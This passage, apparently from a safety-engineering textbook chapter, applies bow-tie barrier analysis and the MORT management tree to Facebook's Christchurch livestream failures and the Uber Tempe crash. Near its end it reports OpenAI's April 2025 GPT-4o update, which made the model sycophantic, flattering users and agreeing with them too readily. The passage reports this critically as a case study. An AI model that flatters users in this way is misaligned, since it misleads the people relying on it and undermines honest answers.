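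The argument about reports is weaker. A 30-second delay would make a report at most 30 seconds later, and in this case nobody reported the video while it was live. The delay wouldn't slow the software either, because it can examine the video as it arrives, while viewers wait. As for the emergency services, police received their first call from the scene about a minute after the shooting began. To alert them sooner, a reviewer would have had to notice the video, work out where it was happening and phone New Zealand within that minute.

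The argument about volume applies only if people have to check every broadcast. Suppose there are 2 million broadcasts a day and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000. Delaying every broadcast by 30 seconds gives the classifier time to score it, and the software then holds only the flagged ones until a reviewer has checked them. This would still interrupt 2,000 harmless broadcasts a day, and the reviewers would have to work quickly. Whether the delay is practical therefore depends on the false alarm rate, which engineers can measure, and not only on the number of broadcasts.

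By June 2019 the case for a delay was stronger, and Facebook should have reconsidered the argument it had made against one in March. According to Gizmodo, the leaked review reports that a retrained detector could flag footage of a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds. With a delay longer than that, the software could stop such a broadcast before any viewer saw the violence, which would move the classifier from the right side of the bow tie to the left. Whether that justifies a lag in every live conversation depends on the retrained detector's miss rate and false alarm rate, which Gizmodo's account does not include.

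### The re-uploads

On the second path, the threat is a person who uploads a copy of the video, and the top event is that copy becoming visible on Facebook. The main barrier was matching software, which computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload and blocks the upload if its hash is close enough to that of a banned video. The software can't recognise a video until somebody has found a first copy, so it couldn't block the live broadcast. A copy was already on a file-sharing site, with a link on 8chan, before anyone alerted Facebook.

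In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after people had posted them. The block rate is therefore:

1,200,000 / (1,200,000 + 300,000) = 80%

A barrier that fails on one demand in five has a PFD of 0.2 and a risk reduction factor of 5. Even by the company's own count, matching did not achieve the tenfold risk reduction conventionally expected of a protection layer. With 300,000 misses, the software would have had to block 2.7 million copies to reach a factor of 10.

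The true rate was probably lower, because the calculation leaves out missed copies that Facebook never found. It also counts every repeated attempt, so a person who tries to upload the same blocked file three times adds three to the blocked total. The table uses illustrative assumptions to show how much these two problems could change the rate.

| Assumption | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Facebook found every copy, and each upload counts once | 80% |
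| Another 100,000 copies stayed up unnoticed | 75% |
| Another 500,000 copies stayed up unnoticed | 60% |
| Facebook found every copy, but each blocked person tried three times | 57% |

A 24-hour total also doesn't show how matching performed over time. Matching presumably worked worst in the first hours, when Facebook knew the fewest versions of the video and public interest was rising. And the rate gives a copy seen by two people the same weight as one seen by 50,000. An investigator would want hourly counts of views before removal.

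The misses happened mainly because people uploaded so many different versions of the video. Facebook found more than 800 that were visually distinct. Rosen describes a core group that kept editing and re-uploading it to defeat detection, and a much larger number of people who changed it unintentionally, for instance by filming a television with a phone. Websites re-cut it, and news channels showed parts of it. By contrast, Rosen says, Facebook's matching had worked well on Islamic State propaganda, which mainstream media don't rebroadcast and few people share.

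If matching had blocked each version as soon as one copy got through, there would have been only about 800 misses. There were 300,000, or 375 per version on average. Either Facebook took a long time to find and add each new version, or matching often failed on versions it already had. The first problem requires people to work faster and the second requires better software, but the published totals aren't enough to tell the two apart.

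During the first day, Facebook banned every copy and excerpt of the video, including those in news reports, so reviewers no longer had to judge why somebody had posted one. It also introduced experimental software that matched the soundtrack, to catch versions whose picture had changed too much for picture matching. On a barrier list for the morning of 15 March, audio matching is "missing" and picture matching is "inadequate".

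Companies that had not hosted the broadcast had the same trouble. Google's Kent Walker, quoted by TechCentral, said the company had kept the livestream off its platforms but then faced a "somewhat unprecedented attack on our services" by groups the gunman had primed. The Royal Commission found that copies reappeared almost as fast as platforms removed them, and that the video's viewers included people in hospital with wounds from the attack.

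### Copies found a year later

In March 2020, Tech Transparency Project's *A Year Later, Christchurch Attack Videos Still on Facebook* identified eight versions of the video that had apparently been on the site since shortly after the attack. NBC News had found more than a dozen six months after the attack. These numbers are small compared with the 4.5 million pieces of attack-related content Facebook had removed by then, but they prove that the count of misses in the first 24 hours was incomplete. They can't be used to work out how incomplete it was, because manual searches find only some of the copies.

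The surviving copies were altered in predictable ways. Some were recordings of another screen, one was in black and white, and at least one ran at a higher speed. Some had added music, which may defeat audio matching as well.

Two of the eight videos carried a notice from Facebook that they might show violent or graphic content. Something had detected violence in them, but the system had then decided to show a warning instead of removing them. That barrier is classed as "failed", and because the fault was in its "decide" element, more training data for the detector would not have fixed it.

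### One condition behind several failures

These failures were related, because each layer could act only on a kind of content that somebody had anticipated. The classifier recognised only what resembled its training examples, and it lacked relevant ones. The accelerated queue was for reports of suicide, and this report was in a different category. The matching software recognised only videos whose hashes it held, and the copies looked different from the original. An attack of a new kind was therefore likely to pass all three layers. The reviewers behind the classifier added no protection, because they depended on it for detection.

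The layers used different software, staff and data, so an investigator using a checklist of shared components might have found few problems. Finding the dependency requires asking what information each layer needs in advance.

This explanation fits the missing live reports less well, because any viewer could recognise a shooting without having seen one before. Live reporting depended on viewers' willingness to report, which the gunman had separately worked to reduce.

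The barrier that worked was the police alert, which didn't depend on any software recognising the video because police learned of the attack from events in Christchurch. The alert came too late to stop the broadcast, but it was the only layer whose detector was outside the platform. A limit on who may broadcast would also be independent of such software, because it works the same way whatever the video contains.

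### Guarding against hindsight

The status update, the 8chan message and the email all came between 8 and 14 minutes before the first shot, and in hindsight they are easy to recognise as warnings. Before accusing anyone of ignoring them, an investigator has to ask who received each one, what else those people were receiving and what they could have done in the time available.

The Royal Commission applied this kind of test to the state. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Information Sheet 1* (2021), the email was the only information about the gunman known to public agencies that could or should have alerted them. The commission found that the Parliamentary Service, one of the recipients, had acted appropriately and within a reasonable time. DW's *Christchurch mosque attacks 'unpreventable,' inquiry finds* (2020) reports that the commission also found the security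 services had paid too little attention to right-wing terrorism, but could have prevented the attack only "by chance".

In October 2023, the coroner's inquiry heard that a parliamentary staff member had phoned the police about the emailed manifesto, and that the call-taker had given the call a lower priority than the calls from the mosques. A senior police communicator accepted that the priority should have been raised. As with the video report that missed Facebook's accelerated queue, the warning reached people who could act, but the category it was given slowed it down. According to Coronial Services of New Zealand's *Recent Updates*, the coroner reserved the findings of this first phase in December 2023 and was to hear further evidence in August 2024 about an emergency exit at one mosque.

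The commission's conclusion about chance has since been challenged. Massey University's *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?* (2026), an opinion article, discusses *He Told Us*, a book for which Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski collected the gunman's earlier social media posts. The article describes an embarrassing gulf between what they found with few resources and what the commission disclosed. That is a fair criticism of the commission's report, but it doesn't show that anyone could have prevented the attack. Wilson and Dziwulski knew whose posts to look for, whereas an agency in 2018 would have had to pick him out from everyone who wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

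None of this settles whether Facebook's barriers were reasonable. New Zealand Police's *Royal Commission of Inquiry into the terrorist attack on Christchurch masjidain* explains that the commission's task was to examine state agencies, and the coroner's list of issues doesn't include Facebook's detection systems. The best evidence therefore comes from two company accounts, Rosen's public post and an internal review. The internal review is franker, since it includes the low score and the five-minute limit, which Rosen's post leaves out.

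Hindsight also makes a lower threshold seem the obvious recommendation. Rosen points out that if the software flagged thousands of livestreamed video games, reviewers could miss the real attack among them. This is a legitimate defence of the threshold but a less convincing one of the training data. Gizmodo notes that Facebook Live already had a reputation for violence, including some killings, so a livestreamed shooting was foreseeable even if the camera angle was new. *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management by Applying Proactive Incident Investigation* recommends examining each failed barrier as an incident of its own, before a major accident occurs. Facebook could have done this after each killing that was livestreamed before 2019.

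### Retraining on body-camera footage

To make up for the missing examples, Facebook assembled police and body-camera videos, footage of recreational shooting, simulations and military videos, partly through its contacts with law enforcement, according to Gizmodo. It used this material to train a detector for first-person shootings, which produced the 12-second figure.

Real attacks were too rare to train on, as Rosen wrote in explaining the miss, but footage that resembled them existed before March 2019, and Facebook was using it within 15 weeks of the attack. The classifier missed the video, then, because nobody had thought this kind of footage worth collecting, and explaining that requires looking at how the company was managed.

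Twelve seconds is the detector's response time. Tests on the Christchurch video could not establish its miss rate, because Facebook had built the detector with that video in mind.

### Later livestreamed attacks

The retrained systems still missed some violence. Gizmodo lists the 2020 killing of a retired police officer, which appeared on Facebook Live, and a man's broadcast of the shooting of a girlfriend a few months later. In August 2021, a man broadcast a bomb threat for hours. The threat involved no shooting, so a detector for first-person shootings had little to recognise. These three cases are not enough to calculate a miss rate, because the shootings that Facebook caught rarely make the news. However, the cases suggest that the company had trained its systems to recognise one more known kind of content without fixing the underlying weakness.

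Copies have remained harder to stop. After a gunman livestreamed an attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert and adviser to the Counter Extremism Project, said millions of people had already watched and shared the video. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and others had signed the Christchurch Call in 2019, promising better detection and checks on livestreaming.

After a later livestreamed shooting in Indiana, *Indiana livestreamed shooting proliferates on X and Facebook*, by the extremism research group ISD, counted 30 full versions on X, with more than 8.9 million views. ISD thought the industry's joint response might not have started because the gunman had no clear ideology. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs that response, and the list in its *Incident Response Activity* has no entry for Indiana. If ISD is right about the reason,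 the problem is the same as with the suicide category, where a fast procedure also depended on somebody filing the event under the expected heading.

GIFCT's procedure lets member companies share hashes of an attacker's video, so that when one platform finds a version, the others can block it. Its operating board must approve each activation. Under the categories it adopted in September 2025, GIFCT declares a "perpetrator content incident" when material made by an attacker is circulating. It listed ten such incidents for 2026 up to 21 October, the date of the latest, which followed an attack in Kuching, Malaysia. From October 2019 to May 2025, it activated the earlier type of procedure for livestreams and similar material nine times. The two figures are hard to compare because the categories changed, and one can't tell from an activation whether any platform's classifier caught a live broadcast.

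The attack on a mosque in San Diego on 18 May 2026, in which three people died, is better documented. GIFCT (2026) activated its response at 11.18 the next morning and ended it just under 46 hours later. In that time, members added about 110 visually distinct items to the shared database. That is far fewer than the 800 versions of the Christchurch video, but the count covers only those hours and includes still images. Members had been exchanging information before the activation, but formal hash sharing began only after copies had had most of a day to spread.

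The live audience in San Diego was again no help. According to Ground News' *Several People Watched San Diego Attack Live on Video Calls, Recordings Show* (2026), at least three people watched, and one urged another to alert the police, but it is unclear whether anyone did. PBS's *Teen who recorded San Diego mosque shooting livestream has been charged* (2026) reports that in August prosecutors charged a 17-year-old viewer in North Carolina with murder by aiding and abetting. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Teen who livestreamed California mosque shooting charged with murder*, the teenager had allegedly agreed before the attack to record the livestream and distribute it. If that is true, one of the few people who could have reported the broadcast was part of the plan to spread it, and an analyst who credits viewer reports on such a path is relying on people who may be part of the threat.

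## Tracing failures to management with the MORT tree

To find out why, before the Christchurch attack, Facebook had not trained its classifier on footage resembling a first-person shooting, an investigator has to look at budgets, responsibilities and how managers decide which risks to accept. The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) is a large diagram of questions to guide this kind of investigation.

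W. G. Johnson, a retired general manager of the US National Safety Council, developed MORT for the US government's nuclear energy agency in the early 1970s. The aim was a tenfold improvement on an already good safety record, according to *MORT User's Manual* (Knox and Eicher, 1992), which turns Johnson's long text into questions for investigators. The Noordwijk Risk Initiative (NRI) published a European version in 2002. Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues revised that version in *NRI MORT User's Manual* (2009) after a team translating it into Dutch found that they first had to clarify the English. The branches described here follow the 1992 manual.

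### Energy, target and barrier

Knox and Eicher define an accident as energy, or a harmful environmental condition, reaching a person or object of value because barriers or controls were missing or inadequate. If nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, the same failure is an incident. The investigator therefore begins by identifying which energy caused the harm, whom or what it reached, and what should have kept the two apart.

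A barrier can be on the energy source, between the source and the target, or on the target, or it can separate them in time or distance. At each position, the investigator checks whether a barrier was possible, whether the organisation provided it, whether people used it and whether it worked. Knox and Eicher also accept a "paper barrier", such as a written procedure that keeps people away from a machine. The CCPS/EI rule is stricter, so some barriers from a MORT analysis will probably not count as barriers in a bow tie.

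### Three branches

The tree has three main branches below the accident. The specific branch (S) covers what went wrong this time, including technical information, readiness for operation, maintenance, inspection, supervision and the emergency response. The management branch (M) covers the organisation's policy, how it carries out that policy, and how it assesses risk. Many findings on the S branch have a counterpart on the M branch. For example, if a chatbot developer raised a filter's threshold without a retest, an analyst would put the untested change on the S branch and the lack of any rule requiring a retest on the M branch.

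The third branch (R) is for assumed risks. An assumed risk is a specific, named event that someone has analysed, quantified where possible, and accepted with the authority to do so. Everything else counts as an oversight or omission.

A deliberate decision can therefore still be an oversight. Suppose the invented chatbot's developer sets the filter to fail open, which raises the daily number of harmful replies from 50 to 69. The increase is an assumed risk if a manager with the authority to accept it knew its size and did so. It is an oversight if an engineer chose the setting to avoid complaints and nobody worked out the effect.

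### Working through the questions

Knox and Eicher recommend using the diagram as a worksheet. Every box starts blue, which means the investigator needs more information. A box turns green if the evidence shows that the item was adequate and red if it was "less than adequate" (LTA). The investigator crosses out boxes that don't apply. Boxes still blue at the end show what the investigator couldn't establish.

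1. State what happened and what the losses were.
2. On a separate sheet, trace the energy and examine each barrier.
3. Work backwards in time through the S branch.
4. Look for the counterpart of each finding on the M branch, and judge the management system as a whole.
5. Check each red box against the test for an assumed risk.

The manual's questions are about what failed in the management system rather than who failed. An investigator should not attribute an accident to a worker's unsafe act until hazard analysis, supervision and the safety review of procedures have all been found adequate.

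### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

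| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from a phone |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
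| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The energy comes from a heavy car moving at about 45 mph, and the target is a pedestrian. Uber's software, Volvo's own emergency braking and the operator should have been barriers between them. The NTSB organised its findings around Uber's safety culture rather than the MORT tree, so the placements in the next table come from applying Knox and Eicher's questions to the NTSB's evidence.

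| Finding | Specific branch | Management branch | Assumed risk or oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's braking disabled | Barrier available but not used | Hazard analysis: comparing alternatives | Oversight |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | Control of the energy | Design: automatic controls and warnings | Closest to an assumed risk; design records would decide |
| Second operator removed | Supervision: review of changes | Hazard analysis: change analysis | Oversight |
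| Operators' videos rarely checked | Technical information: monitoring | Programme review: monitoring and audit | Oversight |
| Software not designed for jaywalkers | Technical information: known hazards | Hazard analysis: information search | Oversight, unless someone approved a delay in fixing it |
| No safety plan or safety department | Support from higher management | Policy; safety analysis plan | Oversight |

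Some boxes are green because the NTSB found that the emergency services responded promptly, the car had no mechanical defect and fatigue was not a factor. The box for preventing a second accident is also green, because Uber stopped road tests at all its sites the next day.

### The disabled braking system

Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

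Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real benefit might have been smaller. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

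Uber's engineers chose to switch the braking off for compatibility reasons, which did not address how much more often the car might hit someone. The NTSB describes no estimate of that added risk, and it judged Uber's risk assessment procedures inadequate. It was possible to provide the barrier. After the crash, Uber changed its own radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority.

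### The one-second delay

Uber's designers worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. So they made it wait one second in an emergency, to give it time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. A chatbot developer who raises a filter's threshold to reduce false alarms makes a similar trade-off.

The delay was only one of three limits on braking, and an investigator who recommended only removing it would have missed most of the problem. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision completely, not to make the impact less severe. It also had to increase the braking force gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking immediately, but with the gradual build-up, would have reduced the impact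 speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The faster build-up that Uber introduced after the crash would have reduced it to a little over 20 mph.

This is the closest the case comes to an assumed risk, because Uber had identified the trade-off and named the operator as the countermeasure. But the software gave no alert when the delay began, so an operator who hadn't seen the hazard got a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. When Uber later phased out the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were then limited to 25 mph instead of 45. A similar trial before the crash could have been part of the analysis that an assumed risk requires. Uber's design records might show whether anyone ran one and who approved the result.

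### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let the company run more cars.

Under MORT, any change is a reason to look for a "counterchange", a measure that makes up for what the change takes away. The tablet offset some of the extra work but not the loss of a second observer, and the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it.

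Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators. This comparison helps guard against hindsight because it shows that a second operator was a practical option before the crash. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' job would be. Managers therefore approved the change without knowing how large the risk was, although someone may have analysed it.

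### Cameras that nobody watched

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened later that evening. A camera recorded this, but the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of this operator's videos before the crash.

Uber already knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It found them by checking videos, which it usually did only after someone had reported a possible violation. A colleague in the passenger seat was the person most likely to report one, so Uber probably also weakened its monitoring when it removed the second operator. An investigator who examined the two findings separately could miss this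 connection.

In their monitoring questions, Knox and Eicher ask whether staff systematically sample for operating errors, using prepared checklists. If Uber had regularly sampled the videos, it would have known how common phone use was. Without those samples, its managers knew of the hazard but could not judge its size, so they had not met the test for an assumed risk.

### A hazard known to the trainers

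Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to simulate them. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the software could not treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as intending to cross the road. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not detect Herzberg's steady movement into the car's path.

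The technical information branch covers knowledge that exists in an organisation but doesn't reach the people who need it, which may be what happened here. Alternatively, the designers may have known about jaywalkers and put off the work. That could count as an assumed risk if someone with authority had analysed and approved the delay.

### Why the assumed risk branch stayed empty

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. On this point, Knox and Eicher ask whether a plan sets out "who does what and when" in analysing hazards.

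This finding helps to explain the others. Nobody had the full-time job of analysing risks and presenting them to a manager who could accept or reject them, so Uber had no reliable way to assume risks in MORT's sense. Its engineers relied on the operator when they disabled Volvo's braking and when they delayed the software's braking. Its operations staff then removed one of the two operators and rarely checked on the other. Someone responsible for the whole system might have noticed that all these decisions depended on the same person.

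The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Under MORT's rule on blame, the investigator can't stop at the operator's inattention, because hazard analysis and supervision had both been less than adequate. The NTSB's own discussion supports looking further, because it describes how people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. Uber should therefore have expected attention to lapse. The 2 to 4 seconds available is also far less than the 15 minutes that Bridges and colleagues require before crediting a plant operator with a tenfold risk reduction.

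### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A shorter tree can cover a language model. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI explained its decisions in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes to training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had probably weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

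| Branch | Finding | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| S: inspection | No test before release measured sycophancy | Red |
| S: communication | The testers' doubts reached the people who made the decision | Green |
| S: response afterwards | OpenAI changed the system prompt, then restored the old model | Green |
| M: change analysis | Nobody had established the combined effect of the training changes | Red |
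| M: acceptance criteria | Good scores could outweigh experts' doubts | Red |

The user trial was also not an independent check. If user ratings helped make the model too agreeable, a trial that measured whether users liked it was poorly suited to detecting the fault. The expert testers judged the model differently, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggests.

By MORT's test, the release was an oversight rather than an accepted risk, because OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts but had not named and analysed the risk behind them. The testers had mostly commented on tone and style and had not identified sycophancy as the problem, although people at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before. OpenAI has since promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the scores look good. That corrects the acceptance criteria on the M branch, whereas a new sycophancy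 test alone would only have corrected the inspection on the S branch.

### Is the tree too long?

The textbook chapter *Management Oversight and Risk Tree* describes the chart as large and complex, with about 1,500 basic items. Knox and Eicher say newcomers will probably find it "somewhat overwhelming", but that many sections won't apply to a given accident. They also say some of the repetition is deliberate, because it is better to raise an important question twice than to miss it. For smaller cases, *Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) Analysis* offers a "Mini-MORT" chart, which first covers which barriers and controls were inadequate and then why management allowed this. Its management items include whether inspections and audits verify that barriers are still in place, which is useful to check for a filter that someone may have switched off.

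A more serious weakness is that the colours don't show how much each failure matters. A missing signature and a disabled braking system both turn a box red, so investigators have to rank the findings by other means, such as Volvo's simulation or the filter's measured miss rate.

### Does "less than adequate" invite hindsight?

The verdict has no built-in threshold, and Knox and Eicher call the judgement "partly subjective". W. G. Johnson's 1973 text was meant to supply the criteria, and the manual refers to it more than 120 times. But the NRI Foundation says the text has become separated from the chart and the manual, so many users probably judge adequacy without it. The criteria also vary in quality. In a passage the NRI Foundation reproduces, Johnson ranks the kinds of support behind MORT's parts, with "innovative hunch" at the bottom.

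Two features of MORT make hindsight bias worse. The manual treats an accident as initial evidence that the system was not ready for operation, although a well-prepared system can also have an accident. The diagram also joins the S and M branches with an AND gate, so both must contribute to any oversight. An investigator who follows the diagram literally will expect to find a management failure before looking for one.

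Investigators can protect themselves by writing down, for each red box, the standard that applied before the event. At Uber, this could be the company's ban on phones, Cruise's use of two operators or the jaywalkers in the training course. For the chatbot's filter, it would be the limit of 38 misses in 500 demands. If no standard existed, the investigator can still recommend a change but has less reason to call the old arrangement a failure. Organisations can also avoid the problem by using MORT before anything goes wrong. Knox and Eicher wrote the manual for evaluating existing safety programmes as well as investigating accidents.

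MORT also gives little help with failures outside the organisation. The NTSB criticised Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing, but regulators appear in Knox and Eicher's questions mainly as sources of requirements and officials to notify.

### Can information count as energy?

According to the NRI Foundation, the MORT programme dealt with hazards such as fire, radiation and occupational disease, in settings from mines to road transport. The idea of energy reaching a target fits Uber's car well but a chatbot's reply badly. A poison recipe causes harm only later, if a reader acts on it, and the victim may never see the text.

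Some of the barrier questions still apply. For example, a developer can limit the "amount" of a risky update by releasing it to a few users first. Others don't apply, because a moving car loses its energy when it stops, but people can keep copying a text or a video, as they did with the Christchurch footage, which had more than 800 versions. A barrier "on the target" also makes little sense when the target is a user who wants the harmful instructions.

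For information harms, it is better to draw the path to harm as a bow tie and use MORT for the management questions, most of which don't depend on energy. If someone raises the chatbot's filter threshold, the bow tie shows which path is now less protected. The investigator can use MORT to find out who approved the change, whether that person had seen the new miss rate, and why nobody enforced the retest that the performance standard requires.
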